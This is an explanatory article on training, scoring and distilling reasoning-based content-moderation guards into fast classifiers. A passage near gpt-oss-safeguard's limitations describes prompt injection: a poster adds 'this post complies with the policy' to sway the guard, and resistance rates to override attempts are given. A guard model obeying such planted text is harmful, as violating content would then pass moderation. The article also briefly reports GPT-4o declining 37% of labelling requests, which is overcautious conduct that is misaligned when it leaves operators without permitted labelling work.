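# Distilling reasoning safety guards into fast direct-label classifiers

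## Reasoning guards, direct-label classifiers and what distillation means

A safety guard is a model that checks text against a set of rules before the text reaches its destination. Companies use guards to screen what users ask a chatbot and what the chatbot answers, and online platforms use them to moderate posts. Most guards compute a risk score for a text and let it through if the score is low enough. *No Free Lunch with Guardrails* (2025) writes this condition as S(y) ≤ τ, where S(y) is the risk score of text y and τ is a threshold that the operator chooses.

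A reasoning guard is a language model that writes out its reasoning about whether content breaks a policy (a set of written rules) before giving a verdict. A direct-label classifier gives the verdict in one step, as a single word or a score. Reasoning guards handle subtle or quickly changing rules well, according to OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), but they take more time and computing power than most platforms can devote to every message. Builders therefore use a reasoning guard, or the reasoning of a stronger model, as a teacher whose outputs train a small, fast student, a process called distillation. Whether distillation is worthwhile depends on how much of the teacher's accuracy on hard cases the student keeps and how often the policy changes, since each change can require new labels and retraining.

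### One post, two routes

Take a gaming forum, invented for illustration, with a short policy: members may not sell cheats, but they may discuss them. A cheat is software that gives a player an unfair advantage, such as an aimbot, which aims the player's weapon automatically. Some months later the moderators will also ban links to free cheats. Under the original policy, this post is clear:

> Selling a private aimbot, undetected since March. 15 euros a month, message me.

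This one is not:

> Been on a private aimbot since March, no ban. The guy who makes it is picky about customers but message me and I'll put in a word.

The person who wrote the second post has nothing to sell and names no price, but is finding customers for someone who does. Two careful moderators could disagree about this post under the same policy. Content is ambiguous when careful judges, or repeated runs of the teacher, disagree in this way.

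A reasoning guard receives the policy and the post together. *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard*, OpenAI's guide to its own open-weight guard, puts the policy in the system message, which holds standing instructions, and the post in the user message. The guide suggests a policy of 400 to 600 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), with definitions, criteria and a few borderline examples. The model then generates its reasoning in a separate channel, followed by a verdict of 1 for a violation or 0 for none. For the ambiguous post, it might reason that the author offers no product, that the policy bans selling, that an introduction helps a sale along, and that no line of the policy covers go-betweens. With some randomness in the sampling, a second run may produce different reasoning and the opposite verdict.

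A direct-label classifier usually receives only the post. It processes the text once and outputs a score, such as 0.60, with no written explanation. The forum removes the post if the threshold is 0.5 and leaves it up if the threshold is 0.7.

### Three kinds of fast classifier

The fast classifier can be a decoder, the kind of language model that generates text from left to right, cut down to a single step. *Shieldstral* (2026) describes a model of 3 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) which answers a yes/no question about a piece of content. Instead of letting the model write, the software looks up the raw scores, or logits, that it assigns to "yes" and "no" as the next token, and turns them into a number between 0 and 1:

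$$s = \frac{\exp(z_{\text{yes}})}{\exp(z_{\text{yes}}) + \exp(z_{\text{no}})}$$

The score depends only on the difference between the two logits. If z_yes is 1.2 and z_no is 0.8, the score is 0.60; a difference of 5 would give 0.99. Production systems already work this way. *Persona Guardrail* (2026) describes a guard that emits one token, allow or block, with a median response time of about 19 to 25 milliseconds. A reasoning guard can also produce a score. In *Reasoning's Razor*, Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (2025) let the model finish its reasoning and then read the probabilities of "Safe" and "Unsafe" where the verdict begins.

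An encoder is built to represent text and does not generate any. Every token can draw on every other token, later ones included, whereas in a decoder each token draws only on what came before it. Na (2026), in *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?*, uses an encoder of 395 million parameters. It turns the whole input x into one list of numbers h, and a linear head, which is a single matrix of weights W, turns h into one score per possible verdict:

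$$h = \mathrm{Enc}(x), \qquad \hat{y} = \arg\max(W h)$$

The verdict ŷ is the label with the highest score. Na attaches three such heads to the same encoder, one each to predict whether the request is harmful, whether the reply is harmful, and whether the reply refuses or complies. Training adjusts both the encoder and the heads.

The lightest design leaves the large model alone. An embedding model, trained earlier for general purposes, converts the text into a fixed list of numbers, and the builder trains only a small network on top. In Tan, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *LionGuard 2*, which screens text for the Singapore government, the embedding has 3,072 numbers. For each category of harm, the last layer of the small network computes

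$$(p_1, p_2) = \sigma(\mathrm{Dense}(h))$$

where h is the network's internal representation of the text, Dense is a layer of weights, and σ squeezes each output into the range from 0 to 1. Here p₁ is the probability of at least a mild violation and p₂ the probability of a severe one. The trained part has 0.85 million parameters, fits in 3.2 megabytes and retrains in under two minutes. That figure flatters the design a little, because the embedding model still has to run on every text and accounts for most of the delay. There is a harder limit as well. If the embedding places "I sell aimbots" and "people sell aimbots" at almost the same point, a small head trained on top will struggle to separate them.

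### A classifier without a policy

A conventional classifier of any of these designs never receives the policy. OpenAI describes the usual procedure as collecting thousands of examples, labeling them under a policy, and training the classifier on the result. The classifier learns whatever features separate the violations from the other examples. If most of the violations in the forum's training data were posts with a price and the words "message me", a classifier that relied on those two features would score well. But it would also pass an offer to swap an aimbot for a rare in-game item and flag a member selling a used keyboard, because the rule against selling cheats appears in the training data only as a pattern in the labels.

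The same fact explains why a policy change is expensive. When the forum bans links to free cheats, a reasoning guard needs one more sentence in its input. The conventional classifier has no slot for that sentence. It will go on giving such links the low scores it learned to give them, until someone relabels posts under the new rule and trains it again. (Some direct-label classifiers, *Shieldstral* among them, do take a policy or a question about the content as input.)

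### What the student learns from

According to *Knowledge Distillation from Neural Networks to Differentiable Logic Networks* (2026), Buciluă and colleagues proposed in 2006 to fit a small model to the predictions of a large group of models. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean named the technique distillation in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015) and trained the student on both the teacher's probabilities and the correct labels.

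Probabilities carry more information than bare verdicts. A label of 1 treats the ambiguous forum post exactly like the open sales pitch. If ten runs of the reasoning guard on the ambiguous post end in "violation" six times, a builder can train on the soft label 0.6 instead. For a soft label q and a student score s, the usual training loss is

$$-\,[\,q \log s + (1-q)\log(1-s)\,]$$

which is smallest when s equals q, so training pushes the student towards 0.6 on that post and towards 1 on the sales pitch. A single run of a reasoning guard is a poor source of soft labels. Chegini and colleagues found that once the model has reasoned, most of its verdict probabilities lie below 0.1 or above 0.9, even where the verdict is wrong.

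Label distillation means training a student on the teacher's verdicts only, hard or soft. Trace distillation adds the reasoning trace, the text that the teacher wrote before its verdict. Hsieh, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Distilling Step-by-Step!*, write the combined objective as

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{label}} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{rationale}}$$

The first term penalises wrong verdicts, the second penalises departures from the teacher's written reasoning, and λ sets the weight of the second. Setting λ to zero gives label distillation. In their set-up the student produces the verdict and the reasoning as two separate tasks, so an operator can ask for the verdict alone. Not all trace distillation allows this. *GuardReasoner* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) trains the student to write the reasoning before the verdict, so the result is another reasoning guard, smaller but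 still slow. A student can also train on reasoning without having to write it in use. *DT-Guard* (2026), for example, describes a guard that trains on reasoning and outputs only labels.

Neither kind of distillation is the same as training on dataset labels, which are the verdicts that come with a public dataset, from human or model annotators. They are easy to confuse because the training calculation is the same whether the verdicts come from a dataset or a teacher. Hsieh and colleagues, for example, use the same label loss for human labels and a teacher's labels. The source of the verdicts matters when interpreting results from the *GuardReasoner* corpus, which has about 127,000 examples. Liu and colleagues gave GPT-4o, a general-purpose model from OpenAI, the content together with the dataset's verdict and asked it for the reasoning steps between them. GPT-4o therefore supplied the traces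 but not the verdicts. Na removes the traces and trains the label-only encoder on the dataset labels. If that encoder does well, the result would be evidence about whether the benchmarks require reasoning. It wouldn't show how much of a teacher's judgement survives distillation, because the encoder wasn't trained on a teacher's verdicts.

Many systems combine several training signals. *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (Islam, Alam and Surdeanu, 2026) trains one student on a teacher's reasoning, the teacher's label probabilities and the dataset labels, and drops the label-probability term for examples where the teacher contradicts the dataset. This is sensible on a public benchmark, but the forum can't check the teacher this way on the day it changes its policy, because nobody has yet labelled anything under the new rule.

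### What the reasoning costs

A language model takes in its whole input in one pass, since all the tokens are there from the start, but it needs a separate pass for each token it generates, as *Efficiently Scaling Transformer Inference* (2022) explains. A guard that writes T tokens of reasoning and then a verdict therefore needs about T + 1 passes, against one for a direct-label classifier. Each pass also costs more in a bigger model, roughly in proportion to its number of parameters. Na combines the two effects:

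$$\frac{\text{cost of reasoning guard}}{\text{cost of classifier}} \approx (T+1) \times \frac{\text{size of reasoning guard}}{\text{size of classifier}}$$

If a guard with 1.24 billion parameters writes 100 tokens of reasoning and the classifier has 395 million parameters, the ratio is 101 × 3.14, or about 317. Real reasoning traces are often longer. The guards that Liu and colleagues trained output around 255 tokens per query, and *AdaGuard* (2026) reports 1,069 tokens for a current guard that always reasons and 669 when the same model chooses when to reason.

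Na's formula counts arithmetic operations and assumes that every step requires a full pass over the input. Serving software normally stores its intermediate results for earlier tokens, so each later step processes only one new token and the arithmetic grows far less than the formula implies. But in the standard case, the server must still read every parameter from memory once per generated token, which *Inference economics of language models* (2025) includes in its cost model. These reads dominate when a server handles one request at a time, and the formula is then roughly right. If the server handles many requests together, one read serves all of them and the ratio shrinks.

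Measured ratios are therefore much lower, also because most compare models of equal or similar size. On one processor, Liu and colleagues timed their 8-billion-parameter guard at 35.8 milliseconds per query, against 13.9 for a version without reasoning that still wrote about 17 tokens, a factor of 2.6. *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (2026) reports 0.664 seconds against 0.067, a factor of ten. Islam and colleagues measured a speedup over their teacher of 19.4 times with one request at a time and 10.9 times with fifty. Operators will probably not get a speedup of 300 times, but even a factor of ten is large for a guard that checks every message.

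### Scoring a guard

Suppose the forum tests a guard on 1,000 posts, of which 100 break the policy. The guard flags 90 posts; 72 of these are violations and 18 are harmless.

Precision is the share of flagged posts that really are violations: 72 of 90, or 80%. Recall is the share of violations that the guard catches: 72 of 100, or 72%. F1, the usual score for guards, is the harmonic mean of the two:

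$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}} = \frac{2 \times 0.80 \times 0.72}{0.80 + 0.72} \approx 0.76$$

The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of the two values, so a guard cannot earn a high F1 by flagging everything.

The false-positive rate is the share of harmless posts that the guard flags, here 18 of 900, or 2%. Even a rate this low can make most flags wrong on live traffic, because violations are usually much rarer there than in test sets. If only 1 post in 100 on the live forum breaks the policy, the same guard at the same threshold will flag 7,200 violations and 19,800 harmless posts in every million. Precision falls from 80% to 27%, and F1 from 0.76 to 0.39.

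This is why operators often fix the false-positive rate first and then measure recall. Recall at 1% false positives is the share of violations the guard catches when its threshold is set to flag at most 1% of harmless content. In the test above, the forum would raise the threshold until it flagged no more than 9 of the 900 harmless posts. If it still flagged 55 violations, recall at 1% false positives would be 55%. The drop in recall can be much larger. One reasoning guard that Chegini and colleagues tested caught 76.9% of violations at its default threshold, where it also flagged 15.3% of harmless content. At 1% false positives, it caught 13.8% of violations.

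For distillation there is one more number, the share of the gap kept:

$$\frac{\text{student} - \text{baseline}}{\text{teacher} - \text{baseline}}$$

The baseline is the same student model trained without help from reasoning. If the baseline has an F1 of 75, the teacher 85 and the distilled student 82, the student has kept 7 of the teacher's 10-point gain, or 70%. Hinton and colleagues reported this kind of figure for speech recognition. A single model classified 58.9% of sound frames correctly, a group of ten models 61.1%, and the student distilled from the group 60.8%, so the student kept 86% of the group's gain.

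The share of the gap that a student keeps means little when the gap is small. With a teacher at 82.5 and a baseline at 82.0, a student at 82.1 has kept 20% and a student at 82.4 has kept 80%. That 0.3-point difference could be noise, since Na reports standard deviations of up to 0.4 points between training runs that differ only in their random seed. Pooling easy and hard posts can also hide a student's losses on the hard ones. Suppose 900 of the forum's 1,000 test posts are clear and every model gets them right, but the teacher gets 80 of the 100 ambiguous posts right and the baseline gets 60. Overall accuracy is then 98% for the teacher and 96% for the baseline, so a student that had lost the teacher's entire advantage on ambiguous posts would still score 96%.

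## Choosing or training the reasoning guard that will act as teacher

A student learns the policy as its teacher applies it, so the builder has to choose a teacher first. The usual choices are to download an open model that already takes a policy as input, to train a smaller model on reasoning traces from a stronger one, or to train a model by reinforcement learning, rewarding it when its verdict matches an expert's. These options differ mainly in what the builder must already have. An open model needs only a written policy. Training on traces usually needs a labelled dataset as well, because in most published work the stronger model is given the correct verdict before it writes its reasoning. Reinforcement learning needs expert verdicts reliable enough to use as a reward.

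### Taking an open model that reads policies

The best-documented open candidate is gpt-oss-safeguard, which OpenAI released in October 2025 in two sizes, with about 120 billion (120b) and 20 billion (20b) parameters. OpenAI started with its open general-purpose gpt-oss models and trained them further to label content under a policy supplied with it. The licence lets anyone use and modify them. Because the policy is part of the input, a forum with a new policy and no labelled posts could start labelling the same day.

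The approach comes from Safety Reasoner, OpenAI's internal model. OpenAI trained it with reinforcement learning on labelling tasks, rewarding verdicts that matched those of human experts, and reports that this taught the model to reason from the policy to the verdict. In some product launches, safety reasoning has used up to 16% of total computing power. Few forums could devote that much computing power to live traffic, but a teacher only has to run while it labels the training data.

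OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) compares the models on an internal test with several policies per item, on a moderation dataset from 2022, and on ToxicChat, a public set of user messages to a chatbot:

| Model | Every policy right (%) | 2022 moderation set (F1) | ToxicChat (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety Reasoner (internal) | 52.2 | 82.8 | 81.3 |
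| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3 | 82.9 | 79.3 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 43.6 | 82.9 | 79.9 |
| gpt-5-thinking | 43.2 | 79.8 | 81.0 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 32.5 | 80.4 | 76.7 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 32.1 | 78.7 | 75.9 |

The extra training raised the larger open model's score by almost 14 points on the internal test but by less than 3 on either public set. Size mattered little. The 20b model scored within 3 points of the 120b model on the internal test and slightly higher on ToxicChat.

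### What 46.3% means for a student

On the internal test, the model receives several policies at once and has to label the content correctly under all of them. One mistake makes the whole item wrong. A score of 46.3% therefore does not mean that most of the model's verdicts are wrong. If each item had n policies and the model judged each one correctly with probability a, independently of the others, it would get the whole item right with probability

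$$a^n = 0.463$$

The accuracy per policy, a, is about 0.86 with five policies and about 0.93 with ten. OpenAI doesn't give the number of policies. If mistakes cluster on difficult content, as they probably do, a is somewhat lower than these estimates. In the five-policy case, Safety Reasoner's 5.9-point lead over the 120b model is equivalent to about 2 points per verdict.

A student that copied such a teacher perfectly would also be right 86% of the time, but a student can be more accurate than its teacher. Suppose the teacher's mistakes are random, so that it mislabels 14 of every 100 nearly identical posts. The student can't tell those posts apart, so if it trains well it will give them all the majority label, which is correct. Now suppose the teacher always lets go-betweens pass, because the forum's policy mentions only selling. The student will learn this mistake too, and more labels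 from the same teacher won't correct it. Only the teacher's consistent mistakes limit the student, and the builder can find them only by checking the teacher's labels against human verdicts.

Some of the missing accuracy comes from asking about many rules at once. OpenAI warns in its user guide that each additional policy in the prompt reduces accuracy by a small but meaningful amount. *SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a much harder test, in which models had to name every rule that a conversation broke. At the easiest level, the policies had 16 independent rules on average. The middle level had about 29 rules, including exceptions and conditions, and the hardest level had everything rewritten in invented terminology. Given the full policy, gpt-oss-safeguard-120b found exactly the right set of rules in 38.6% of cases at the easiest level, 2.0% at the middle level and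 0.2% at the hardest.

Zhang and colleagues then asked about one rule at a time, with the related parts of the policy already identified. The same guard rose to 46.5%, 42.3% and 8.0%. GPT-5.5, the general-purpose model with the best overall score on full policies, got 47.8%, 51.5% and 12.1% in this format. So the open guard can judge a single rule fairly well, including its exceptions, but does worse when it has to combine thirty. No user is waiting during a labelling run, so the guard can check one rule at a time, although somebody first has to work out which exceptions belong to which rule.

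Longer reasoning improves accuracy less reliably. The guard has three settings for reasoning effort, and *AdaGuard* compares them for the 20b model. Average F1 was 90.5 at low effort, 90.0 at medium and 82.0 at high, while the output grew from about 200 tokens to 1,600. Truncated answers may explain part of the drop, since OpenAI's guide advises against capping the output. When Zhang and colleagues tested GPT-5.5, the highest effort hardly helped on independent rules but added 14.5 points to the rule-matching score on the policies with invented terminology. For a short policy like the forum's, low effort is the sensible starting point.

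OpenAI also states that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of high-quality labelled examples can still outperform gpt-oss-safeguard when it reasons directly from the policy. OpenAI gives no figures, but the statement is striking because it developed the guard. A platform that already has that many expert labels for a stable policy probably doesn't need a teacher. The case for a teacher is strongest when those labels don't exist, such as on the day the forum bans links to free cheats.

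OpenAI did not train the guard's reasoning traces to meet a separate standard, and warns that they can contain invented content, including language that does not reflect the policy in hand. This is a serious problem for a builder who wants to train a student on the traces, but a minor one for a builder who keeps only the verdicts. The guard may also follow instructions contained in the posts it classifies. In a chat test where a user message tried to override the system message, the 120b model resisted 73% of the time and the 20b model 51%, both worse than the gpt-oss models they came from. This was not a classification test, and OpenAI doesn't recommend the guard for chat. But the forum's posts also go into the user message, and a cheat seller may well try adding "this post complies with the policy".

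### Training on a stronger model's traces

A builder who wants a teacher that is smaller or specialised in one kind of content can train it on a stronger model's reasoning. Liu and colleagues trained GuardReasoner this way in three stages.

The first stage produced the corpus described earlier, in which GPT-4o explains the verdicts already in the datasets. The conversations come from four public datasets, the largest of which, WildGuardTrain, supplied about 87,000 examples. GPT-4o was instructed to keep each step as small as possible and to make its conclusion agree with its reasoning. The traces average 3.6 steps.

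The next stage was ordinary supervised training of Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters. The model receives an instruction I, the user's prompt X and the chatbot's response S, and learns to produce the reasoning R followed by the labels Y. Training minimises

$$-\log P_\theta(R, Y \mid I, X, S)$$

where θ stands for the model's parameters. The result is a guard that reasons in the style of GPT-4o but has never had to find out which of its own lines of reasoning lead to mistakes.

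The last stage deals with that. Liu and colleagues ran the trained model several times on each training example, with enough randomness for the runs to differ, and kept the examples on which some runs reached the dataset's label and others did not. These are ambiguous cases in the sense used earlier, except that the dataset decides who is right. Three more models, trained on different parts of the data, supplied further examples of the same kind. For each example the researchers paired one correct output with one incorrect output and applied direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method that trains a model to favour one output over another:

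$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\alpha \log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{P_\theta(\text{correct})}{P_{\text{ref}}(\text{correct})} - \beta \log \frac{P_\theta(\text{incorrect})}{P_{\text{ref}}(\text{incorrect})}\right)$$

P_θ is the probability the model now gives to an output, reasoning included, and P_ref is the probability it gave before this stage began. The loss falls as the correct output gains probability relative to the incorrect one. The constant β controls how close the model stays to its starting point. The weight α ranges from 0.8 to 1.2 and is higher for examples on which more of the runs were wrong. This stage used about 15,000 pairs for the 8-billion-parameter model.

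The supervised stage brought the 8-billion-parameter model to an average F1 of 83.3 over three tasks (detecting harmful prompts, harmful responses and refusals), and the preference stage raised it to 84.0. How much of this comes from reasoning depends on the baseline. The same base model trained only on verdicts scored 78.9 with WildGuardTrain and 67.5 with all four datasets, which puts the gain at either 4 to 5 points or about 16. The smaller gain is easier to believe, although the four-dataset baseline looks fairer because it used the same mix of data as GuardReasoner. Adding data should not lower F1 by 11 points, and most of the drop came from refusal detection, where F1 fell from 87.7 to 56.6. In other experiments, traces added no accuracy over a well-trained label-only model.

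GuardReasoner also outscored GPT-4o, the model that wrote its traces, by 84.1 to 78.6. This is less surprising given that GuardReasoner took its verdicts from the datasets, not GPT-4o, and trained on conversations much like those in the tests. GPT-4o also declined 37% of the test requests on average, apparently because they contained harmful material, and Liu and colleagues counted each declined request as a verdict of "harmful" or "refusal". It makes sense to check how often a commercial general-purpose model declines such material before using it as a teacher on a hundred thousand posts about violence or fraud.

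Both training stages together took only about 30 GPU-hours on Nvidia H100s for the largest model, not counting the use of GPT-4o.

In *ThinkGuard*, Wen, Zhou and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o and a 70-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, an open reasoning model, write critiques explaining the labels in BeaverTails, a public safety dataset. They then trained Llama Guard 3, an 8-billion-parameter guard from Meta, to give its verdict first and its critique afterwards, so an operator can stop the output after the verdict.

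ThinkGuard averaged an F1 of 74.8 over four benchmarks, against 72.3 for the same model trained on labels alone. The label-only version scored higher on BeaverTails itself (83.7 to 82.3) but lower on ToxicChat (56.0 to 63.5), so the critiques seem to have helped most on content unlike the training data. When Wen and colleagues put the explanation before the verdict, accuracy on BeaverTails fell from 81.2% to 78.1%. Because ThinkGuard normally writes its explanation after the verdict, the explanation can't change the verdict, and in use the model is closer to a direct-label classifier that can explain itself on request than to a reasoning guard.

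### NVIDIA's controlled comparison

GuardReasoner and ThinkGuard each changed several things at once. *Safety Through Reasoning* (Sreedhar, Rebedea and Parisien, 2025), an NVIDIA study, kept the base model fixed (Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters) and varied the training. DeepSeek-R1 received each conversation from two public datasets, with the list of harm categories and the correct labels, and reasoned about why the labels applied. The prompt told it not to mention that it had seen the labels.

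The researchers read 100 traces and found frequent repetition, explicit references to the given labels and overlong deliberation. They filtered the traces using text patterns that catch label mentions and overlong deliberation, a check for repeated word sequences, and a language model that judges the quality of each trace. They regenerated traces that failed and refined the filters over several rounds. Without this filtering, a guard might learn to write that "the ground truth label is harmful" about content that nobody has labelled.

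The table gives average F1 for models trained on WildGuardMix, the collection WildGuardTrain comes from. DynaGuardrail and CoSA test guards on policies absent from the guards' training. CoSA's policies can contradict the usual safety rules, for example by allowing slurs in a game or graphic descriptions in legal work.

| Training data | Safety benchmarks | DynaGuardrail | CoSA |
|---|---|---|---|
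| Verdicts only, full set | 83.2 | 87.1 | 81.8 |
| Long traces, full set | 84.1 | 87.6 | 88.2 |
| Long traces, 5,000 examples | 84.2 | 87.9 | 86.2 |
| Long traces, 500 examples | 82.8 | 87.0 | 86.0 |
| One-sentence traces | 84.1 | 87.6 | 83.7 |

On the ordinary safety benchmarks, reasoning raised the average score by only about 1 point, and results varied between datasets. F1 rose from 72.4 to 79.3 on OpenAI's moderation set but fell from 81.2 to 77.0 on the chatbot responses in the Aegis 2.0 test set. The large gain was on CoSA, where the guard has to apply the policy it is given instead of what it learned in training. This ability is more useful in a teacher, because a forum's rules rarely match the harm categories of a public dataset.

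Training on 5,000 traces worked about as well as training on the full set, and the safety average varied by only half a point across four random samples of that size. Smaller samples could also work, but they needed more repetition. The 500-example model in the table went through its data 50 times, while models trained on 500 examples for the standard number of passes averaged only 74.6. These results make it realistic to train a teacher for a single platform. They do not show that training with reasoning requires fewer examples than training on labels alone, because the published tables include no label-only model trained on the same 5,000 examples.

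Trace length made no difference on the safety benchmarks. DeepSeek-R1 condensed its own traces from an average of 15 sentences and around 300 tokens to a single sentence of about 15 tokens, and the guard trained on those sentences scored the same 84.1. It took 35% longer to run than a guard without reasoning, while the guard trained on long traces took 171% longer. On CoSA, however, the one-sentence guard lost 4.5 of the 6.4 points that long traces had gained.

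That difference deserves some caution, because repeated runs of the long-trace guard on CoSA had a standard deviation of 2 points. The result was also weaker in a second set of experiments, on Google's Gemma 3 with 4 billion parameters. One-sentence traces again scored lower than long traces on CoSA (81.9 versus 83.7), but they scored higher on DynaGuardrail (86.6 versus 83.0). Long traces are probably still the safer choice for a teacher, because the extra delay matters little when the teacher labels data offline.

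Training on a wider variety of rules helped more with unfamiliar policies. Sreedhar and colleagues added 1,080 dialogues, each with its own instructions about which topics the chatbot may discuss, and had DeepSeek-R1 write reasoning for these as well. With this addition, the CoSA score of the guard trained on 5,000 safety examples rose from 86.2 to 90.9. They also trained a guard that can run with or without reasoning, which scored higher than the label-only model on the safety benchmarks when run without it.

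### Traces that justify a known label

GuardReasoner, ThinkGuard and the NVIDIA guards were all trained on reasoning traces that a stronger model wrote after being given the label. If x is the content, y its label and r the trace, the stronger model sampled its traces from P(r | x, y). The trained guard isn't given y, so it has to sample its reasoning from P(r | x) and then reach a verdict. Traces written with the label known are not good examples of how to do that, because they can take a side in the first sentence. A guard that imitates them commits to a verdict before it has examined the content, and the rest of its trace defends that choice. This may be one reason why one sentence of reasoning did as well as fifteen on the safety benchmarks, though none of these studies tested that explanation.

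Wrong or odd labels cause a second problem, because a capable model can produce an argument for almost any label. Wen and colleagues print a trace about a chatbot that explains how to ride the subway without paying. The dataset files this under a category that covers violence, aiding and abetting, and incitement. The model first reasons, sensibly, that fare evasion is a form of theft. It then justifies the violence part of the label by suggesting that a fare dodger might resist when caught. A student trained on this trace would learn that fare evasion is violent, along with the argument for it.

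Labels like that are not rare. Liu and colleagues had three people recheck test items on which GuardReasoner disagreed with the official label, and the corrections raised its F1 on harmful prompts from 81.1 to 89.9. The corrected score favors the model, since the annotators saw its explanations and rechecked only its apparent mistakes. Even so, if the test labels contain that many errors, the training labels from the same family of datasets probably do too, and GPT-4o wrote a confident justification for each wrong label.

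The problem is worst for ambiguous cases. If one annotator marked the forum's go-between post as a violation, the trace will contain an argument that an introduction is part of a sale. A different annotator might have passed the post, which would have produced an equally firm argument that the author sells nothing. A builder who wants soft labels needs the teacher to convey that the policy leaves the question open, but neither trace includes this.

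An alternative is to let the stronger model reason without seeing the label and keep only the traces that reach the correct one. This prevents the model from rationalising a label it was given, but it also discards every example the model always gets wrong, including many of the hard ones. GuardReasoner's preference stage partly addresses rationalisation because it compares outputs that the guard produced without seeing the label, but it still rewards bad reasoning that happens to end in the right verdict. Sreedhar and colleagues list as a limitation that they did not thoroughly check whether their traces were correct. Unchecked traces are less of a problem for a builder who needs only the teacher's verdicts than for one who plans to train a student on the traces.

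### Reinforcement on expert judgements

Reinforcement avoids borrowed reasoning altogether. The guard writes its own traces, and only its results earn a reward. The version in most recent guard research is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), where "policy" means the model's way of behaving and not a set of content rules. The model answers the same question several times, each answer i receives a reward r_i, and training compares that reward with the rest of the group:

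$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

Training makes answers with a positive A_i more likely and answers with a negative A_i less likely. Suppose ten runs on the go-between post give "violation" six times, and an expert agrees that it is a violation. With a reward of 1 for matching the expert and 0 otherwise, the six correct runs get an A of about +0.8 and the four wrong ones about −1.2. If all ten runs agree, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from the post. With this simple reward, the model learns only from cases where its runs disagree, so the quality of the labels on ambiguous content matters more here than in supervised training.

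That may help to explain why published results are mixed. Safety Reasoner, trained on expert judgements, has the best score on OpenAI's internal test. Sreedhar and colleagues tried GRPO with public dataset labels and could not improve on their supervised guard. Their best attempt, on examples that the guard got right only some of the time, gained 1 point on one benchmark and lost 1 to 2 points on all the other safety benchmarks. Models trained this way also tended to miss more harmful content. Sometimes-wrong examples from a public dataset are exactly where one would expect to find wrong labels, and reinforcement will push a model towards a wrong label as hard as towards a right one. (This is a guess about the cause. The researchers varied the settings widely and present the outcome simply as a negative result.)

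*AdaGuard*, from the bank Capital One, had more success. Its guard, based on a Gemma 4 model, went through supervised training and then GRPO, using policies and verdicts that language models had generated and human annotators had spot-checked. Per-policy F1 on unseen kinds of policy rose from 74.8 for the base model to 76.5 after supervised training and 80.1 after GRPO. Part of the gain from GRPO may come from more frequent reasoning. The guard can choose when to reason, and it did so for fewer than 1% of policies after supervised training and 32% after GRPO.

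The reward in this system depends on whether reasoning changed the verdict. For each policy on which the guard chose to reason, the training software also had it give a verdict without reasoning. Late in training, reasoning had corrected a wrong verdict in about 23% of these cases and made a correct one wrong in about 17%. The net benefit is modest, and data labeled by a reasoning guard will include some errors that reasoning introduced. Reasoning helped mainly on hard cases, where the language models used to generate the data had disagreed with each other. It raised F1 on these cases by 7 to 9 points, both before and after supervised training, but barely changed scores on easy cases.

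For most platforms, the obstacle to using reinforcement learning is getting enough expert verdicts. *RSafe* (2025) also applies it to a guard's reasoning, to try to improve performance on new categories of harm, but an algorithm can't supply the judgements that define a forum's own rules. A platform with thousands of careful verdicts could also train a direct-label classifier on them without a teacher. Reinforcement learning makes more sense for an organisation like OpenAI, which enforces many policies, revises them often, and can spread the cost of one good teacher over all of them.

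### Open reasoning guards in 2026

The models from 2025 are still the usual baselines. *PolicyMem* (September 2026) compares against both GuardReasoner and the NVIDIA study's Nemotron-Safety-Reasoning. *GuardReasoner-Omni* (2026) extends GuardReasoner's approach to images, video and audio, which matters to a forum only if its members post cheats as screenshots or clips. SingGuard, which *AdaGuard* describes as its closest predecessor, accepts policies at run time and reasons at length only when its confidence is low.

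Capital One's guard has only about 4 billion parameters but nearly matches gpt-oss-safeguard-20b at low reasoning effort, with an average F1 of 90.3 against 90.5. It scored higher on unseen policies, 88.2 against 86.7, but those policies came from the same synthetic process as its training data. The researchers have so far promised to release the dataset and training recipe, but they do not mention releasing the trained model.

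Gemma 4 with 26 billion parameters, an open general-purpose model with no training as a guard, had the best score on those unseen policies, 88.8. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, general-purpose models also beat gpt-oss-safeguard by a wide margin on full policies with exceptions. A current general-purpose model therefore belongs on the shortlist with the dedicated guards, if it doesn't refuse to read the content. The forum can compare the candidates on posts that its own moderators have labelled, including plenty of go-betweens. Three hundred posts would measure an accuracy of 86% to within about 4 points either way, which is enough to reject a bad teacher but not to distinguish two good ones that differ by 2 points.

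## Labelling training data with the reasoning guard

Once the forum has chosen a teacher, it can start labelling posts. Most of the work is routine, but two problems need care. The teacher will label some posts differently from one run to the next, and it will mislabel others in every run.

### The labelling run

The posts should come from the forum's own traffic if possible. Lu and Smith (2025) point out in *Feeding LLM Annotations to BERT Classifiers at Your Own Risk* that with real text, the student inherits only the teacher's labelling errors. If a language model writes the text too, the student also inherits that model's errors about what people post.

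A random sample will contain few violations. If 1 post in 100 breaks the policy, 20,000 posts will include about 200, so the forum will have to add posts found by a keyword search or its old filter. It should also add harmless posts with the same keywords, or the student may learn to flag any post containing "aimbot". *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes a similar step for the guards built by Alibaba's Qwen team, which paired "How to make a bomb" with "How to make a cake" so that the guards would not treat "make" as a sign of danger. The proportion of safe examples matters too, since doubling it in the team's early tests moved some borderline verdicts from unsafe to safe.

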